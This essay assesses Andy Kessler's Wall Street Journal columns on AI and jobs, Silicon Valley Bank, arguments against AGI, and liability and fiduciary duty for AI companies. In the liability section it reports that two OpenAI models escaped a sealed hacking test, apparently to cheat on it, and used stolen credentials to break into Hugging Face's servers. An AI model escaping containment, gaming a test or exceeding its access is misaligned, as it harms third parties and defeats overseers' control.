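Kessler made the same argument about AI in a 2023 column, "Ignore the Hysteria on AI and Jobs", which began with a public radio interviewer telling him that technology had to stop destroying careers. An approving blog post by the mortgage lender JVM Lending, *A.I. Will Create Far More Jobs Than It Kills*, quotes his main evidence, a 2022 paper that found about 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. He adds that Goldman Sachs "goes further" and credits new positions created by technology with 85 percent of employment growth over 80 years.

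These are one finding, because Goldman took the 60 percent from the same research. American employment grew from under 50 million in 1940 to about 156 million in 2018, and 60 percent of 156 million is about 94 million, which is roughly 85 percent of the growth. The paper, by David Autor and colleagues, is also less comforting than Kessler suggests. Until 1980, new kinds of work appeared mostly in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, they have appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A typist who loses her job may not qualify for the new professional work or want the new service work.

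Kessler is right that people have predicted mass unemployment before. In *No, AI Robots Won't Take All Our Jobs*, Atkinson (2025) cites a 2013 estimate by two Oxford researchers that new technology put 47 percent of American jobs at risk. More Americans had jobs in 2025 than in 2013.

In *AI*, a response to Kessler's column on whether machines can think, a National Review writer grants that new jobs may one day replace the old ones, but asks what happens "in the interlude". He expects AI to eliminate higher-level jobs than earlier inventions did, so that many of the unemployed will find that their skilled, high-status occupations no longer exist. That prediction is awkward for Kessler because he put writing code first in his 2011 list of creators' work, and his margin surplus depends on Americans being paid to think.

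Kessler partly answered this in his 2023 column. Progress will always "eat people", he wrote, so workers need "education, training and temporary safety nets" to reach better jobs, though not a universal income. This is a concession, because in the Staples column he had told the government to get out of the way. Solon and Gramm reject even this limited help in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, a 2026 article in the same newspaper, arguing that such programmes have failed before and could leave millions of people idle.

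So far the interlude has hardly begun. In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) wrote in October that there was little evidence of AI affecting employment outside a few narrow sectors. He added that even a huge rise in productivity need not eliminate jobs, because people could work shorter weeks. Baker is as calm about this as Kessler, though their politics differ. In *On the Money* (2026), he notes that American productivity grew by about 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, enough to more than double output per hour, without mass unemployment. He argues that most workers shared in the gains because the laws and institutions of the time promoted equality, whereas Kessler expects the market to spread the gains by itself.

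## What does he argue in his Wall Street Journal column, and what does he say about AI?

Kessler was writing occasional opinion pieces for the Wall Street Journal by January 2004, when he told its readers how he had published *Wall Street Meat* himself. "Inside View" was a regular column by 2018, since it won him a Loeb Award for business commentary in June 2019 and the judges consider work from the previous year.

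The Wall Street Journal says Kessler's column covers technology and markets "and where they intersect with culture", a broad remit. In the summer of 2020 he wrote about a DNA test that detects illnesses earlier and a brief, odd trip to China to pass on financial tips. He also defended large technology companies against legislators who wanted antitrust action, and urged President Trump, then behind in the polls, to make bolder proposals.

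### Silicon Valley Bank

His most disputed column, "Who Killed Silicon Valley Bank?", appeared within days of the bank's failure on March 10, 2023. Most of it is a conventional account of a bank that mishandled interest-rate risk. Start-ups had deposited far more venture capital than the bank could lend out, so it bought long-term bonds that paid little. Then the Federal Reserve raised rates. A ten-year bond paying 1.5 percent is worth about 80 cents on the dollar once new bonds pay 4 percent. The bank sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and tried to raise capital, which alarmed its depositors, who withdrew $42 billion in a day.

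Kessler then cited the bank's proxy statement, which described a board that was 45 percent women and included "1 Black", "1 LGBTQ+" and "2 Veterans". He wrote that he was "not saying 12 white men would have avoided this mess", but that the company "may have been distracted by diversity demands". Jason Koebler of Vice asked in a headline whether the bank had died "because one Black person was on its board", and Kyle Barr of Gizmodo wrote that the newspaper thought the bank had "woked itself into bankruptcy".

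Both headlines exaggerate a hedged remark, but Kessler's evidence for it was a count of directors by demographic group, which can't show how the board spent its time. At the time, Nasdaq, where the bank's shares traded, required listed companies to publish their directors' sex, race and sexual orientation in much the same form.

That April, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's review of the bank, which supports the first part of Kessler's column. It found that the bank's managers had removed protection against rising rates and had changed the assumptions in their risk models instead of reducing the risk. The bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. Directors did not get adequate information from managers or hold them to account, and the Fed's supervisors were slow to make the bank fix its problems. The review did not list diversity efforts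 among the causes.

### Thirty-five thousand decisions

Kessler's main column against artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, probably dates from around the start of 2024. National Review quoted it together with Orlowski's essay *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (December 28, 2023), which mocked politicians for fearing a technology that may never exist.

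In the column Kessler predicted that technologists would soon declare that machines had passed the Turing test, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His prediction came true in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that questioners mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the real person 73 percent of the time when it played a human character.

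He was less careful with Alan Turing, writing that Turing predicted machines would successfully imitate humans 70 percent of the time by 2000. Turing wrote in 1950 that the questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly, so the machine needed to succeed only 30 percent of the time. Kessler also ends by agreeing with Turing that the question "Can machines think?" is too meaningless to discuss. But in his next sentence, Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

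Kessler's main argument in the column is that computers beat people at chess and Go because these are finite games with fixed rules, whereas "life doesn't have rules". He cites a University of Leicester researcher's estimate that people make more than 35,000 conscious decisions a day. He concludes that a computer would have to work through more than 10 to the 100,000th power moves, or "roughly 35,000 factorial", to emulate a person.

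The estimate is doubtful because it allows only about 1.6 waking seconds per conscious decision. The factorial is also the wrong formula. It counts the orders in which 35,000 different things can be arranged, which is about 10 to the 143,845th power. The number of ways to make 35,000 choices depends on how many options each one has. With two options each, it is about 10 to the 10,536th power, and with ten it is 10 to the 35,000th. Even with these corrections, no computer could check all the possibilities, including in the two-option case.

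But a machine does not have to compare every possibility. A game of Go offers about 250 legal moves a turn and lasts about 150 turns, which gives around 10 to the 360th power possible games. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, ignored nearly all of them. One neural network picked out a few promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and the program used both to decide which lines to search. DeepMind reported that in an earlier match AlphaGo had examined thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov. Kessler mentions both machines in the column, so his own example undermines his conclusion. People are intelligent without comparing 10 to the 100,000th power possibilities, so that number doesn't rule out an intelligent machine.

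Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in a book that the human brain is too complex to model. In a related reply, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) objected that they had shown only that modeling it is impractical with current mathematics, and had not ruled out other approaches. Kessler's shorter argument does not rule them out either.

His point about rules is stronger without the arithmetic. Go has a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each result, while most of life rarely gives such a clear result. But AI now does well at some tasks whose rules nobody can write down. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting programs on questions about world events. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues,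 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did, and raised almost three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. These results contradict the idea that computers win only in "worlds of defined rules". But forecasts can eventually be checked against events, and donations can be counted, so the results are weaker evidence about work that has no agreed measure of success.

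Kessler also argues that machines lack an inner voice and self-awareness. That may be true, but AGI as most people define it doesn't require either, because a program can forecast an election correctly without being aware of anything. He grants that AI is much more than "autocompletion" and "will outpace humans in many areas".

### Running out of words and money

In October 2024, Kessler gave more practical reasons for doubt in "AI Can't Teach AI New Tricks", which MishTalk's *Is AI Smarter than a 1-Year-Old?* quotes at length. The first was Moravec's paradox, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. Kessler also quoted Apple researchers who thought that language models could not reason logically and only imitated reasoning in their training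 data. That view became much harder to defend in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson describes the release in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Kessler also worried that AI models would run out of text to learn from. Models at the time learned from about 30 trillion words, and a thousandfold increase over a decade would require 30 quadrillion, more than he thought people had written. Some researchers expected the supply to run out between 2026 and 2032. He argued that AI-generated text could not fill the gap, because models trained on it suffer "model collapse" and produce gibberish.

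Ilia Shumailov and colleagues did demonstrate such a collapse in 2024, by training each new model on the output of the one before. Developers can avoid it by keeping human text in the training data and discarding bad output. In mathematics and programming they have a better method, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever led to the right ones. AI can therefore teach AI new tricks where answers can be checked, though this helps less with writing a novel or a eulogy.

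The column is best on money, where Kessler writes like the analyst he used to be. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, expected to lose $5 billion that year, and forecast that revenue would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2029. To get there, revenue would have to grow about 93 percent a year for five years. He also cited an estimate by David Cahn, of the venture capital firm Sequoia, that the industry needed $600 billion of revenue to pay for the equipment it had bought.

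Kessler did not abandon his rule about memory chips, which implies that people should eventually find enough new uses for cheaper computing that it pays for itself, but he doubted that those uses would arrive soon enough for the people buying the chips. He concluded that AI would improve life, but that "it isn't a straight line up". *Going Big with Andy Kessler*, a March 2026 podcast from Going Big! with Kevin Gentry, introduces him as an "innovation optimist".

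### "Who's liable?"

That summer, events in AI gave Kessler a more urgent subject. *Do You Know Who Pays If Your AI Agent Goes Rogue?*, another Wall Street Journal opinion article, by Segram, recounts how two OpenAI models escaped a sealed test of their hacking skills in July 2026, apparently to find a way to cheat on it. They reached the internet and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay called "We must pace the frontier".

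In his September 27 column, *The Real AI Fear*, Kessler (2026) advised readers to ignore "the noise" about escaped agents, extinction and guardrails and to ask "Who's liable?" He argued that liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, makes companies safer more effectively than regulation does.

His evidence comes from cars. With "Level 2" automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At "Level 3", the driver can read a book until the car signals the driver to take over. BMW and Mercedes had German approval for Level 3 driving, but in 2026 both paused it and went back to Level 2, citing costs. Kessler is "convinced the real reason is liability", because a court would probably blame the driver for a Level 2 crash and the carmaker for a Level 3 one.

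Liability may well have played a part, but the companies' explanation is plausible too. BMW charged about €6,000 for a system that worked only on motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour, so few buyers had much reason to want it. Mercedes had said publicly in 2022 that it would accept responsibility while its system was driving, so it already knew about the risk. Waymo, whose robotaxis Kessler places at Level 4, carries passengers even though there is no driver who could be held liable.

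In this example, the company also withdrew its product rather than making it safer. If a Level 3 car crashes less often than a human driver, fear of lawsuits has kept a safer car off the road. *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises the same concern about software, warning that liability could bring two decades of American innovation "to a dramatic halt". Kessler usually worries that regulation, rather than liability, will stop innovation.

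The economics behind his preference is still respectable. Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company $10 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points. If the company must pay for accidents, the safeguard saves it $20 million on average, so it will buy the safeguard without an official telling it to. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1984 that liability works best when companies understand their own risks better than regulators do, which is often true of AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a Harvard law journal article, argues that rapid technological change does not necessarily call for rapid lawmaking.

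Others see less of a conflict between safety rules and success. When the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. In aviation, for example, American regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and its maker still faces lawsuits if it crashes.

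### A duty of loyalty

In August 2026 Kessler suggested that AI companies are already "covered by common-law fiduciary responsibility". A fiduciary duty is the duty of loyalty and care that a trustee owes a beneficiary or a lawyer owes a client, and common law is the law that judges develop case by case. If he is right, no new statute is needed to impose this duty on AI companies.

Such a duty would go further than an ordinary promise not to be careless. If a company's financial adviser chatbot steered a widow into a fund that secretly paid the company a commission, in an ordinary negligence case she would have to show that careless advice cost her money. A court enforcing a duty of loyalty could make the company hand over the commission even if the fund had done well.

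Some scholars want the law to work this way. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that companies deploying AI as an adviser, therapist or companion invite the kind of trust that fiduciary law protects, and that courts could recognise a fiduciary duty now. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), Erickson wants designers to build chatbots to a similar standard.

But Kessler states as existing law what these writers are proposing. Marks recounts that Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed more than a decade ago that digital platforms should be "information fiduciaries", but the idea "never took hold in law". TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* quotes with approval the law professor Nita Farahany: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." Marks would not apply the duty to every AI company. He would look at how a company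 markets its system, what the system claims to be and how people rely on it, so a medical chatbot might qualify but a tool for formatting spreadsheets would not.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a deeper objection to the platform proposal in 2019. A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit when users spend more time on the platform or reveal more about themselves. A court would have to decide whether the users' or the shareholders' interests come first.

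Even a well-established fiduciary duty would do little about the events that prompted Kessler's September column. Fiduciaries owe loyalty to the people who trust them, and Hugging Face was not relying on OpenAI's models when they broke into its servers. Hugging Face would need an ordinary claim, such as negligence. American courts have begun to hear such claims over AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue negligence and product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

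### Harm too large to pay for

Liability deters a company much less when the harm could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion sells a product with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but bankruptcy limits the company's own expected loss to $1 billion. The company would therefore refuse to spend $5 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though it would save society twice that much. Shavell considered this one of the main reasons to regulate companies in addition to allowing lawsuits.

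Proof is another difficulty. Hyperdimensional notes that most liability law concerns physical harm, and that lawyers often struggle to show that software caused it. The Hugging Face case was unusually simple because OpenAI had built the models, was running them, and announced its role five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Segram expects the next case to involve a company such as a bank, running a licensed model that another firm installed on computers the bank doesn't control. He cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only about one organisation in five kept a real-time list of the AI agents it was running, and a victim would struggle to sue over an agent whose owner doesn't know it exists.

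Lawmakers can make proof easier. A European Union directive that member states must apply from December 9, 2026 treats software as a product. It lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

When a company could cause more harm than it could pay for, governments usually require it to carry insurance. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of cover for each site and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, for a total of about $16 billion. Because insurers would have to pay for an accident, they have a reason to inspect plants and charge more for dangerous ones. AI is harder to insure because insurers have little history from which to calculate premiums. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators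 to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

Extinction would leave nobody to sue and nobody to collect damages, so asking "Who's liable?" can't deter it directly. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punishing near misses instead. If a company's AI caused modest damage in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. Hugging Face might then recover far more than the cost of cleaning its servers, and OpenAI would have reason to fear the next escape before it became a disaster. But American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the actual loss will seldom stand, although it has sometimes counted likely harm as well as actual harm. Weil's proposal would probably need legislation to work at the scale he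 intends. Compulsory insurance would certainly need it, along with officials to decide how much cover is enough, so both remedies bring back some of the regulation that Kessler considers less effective.
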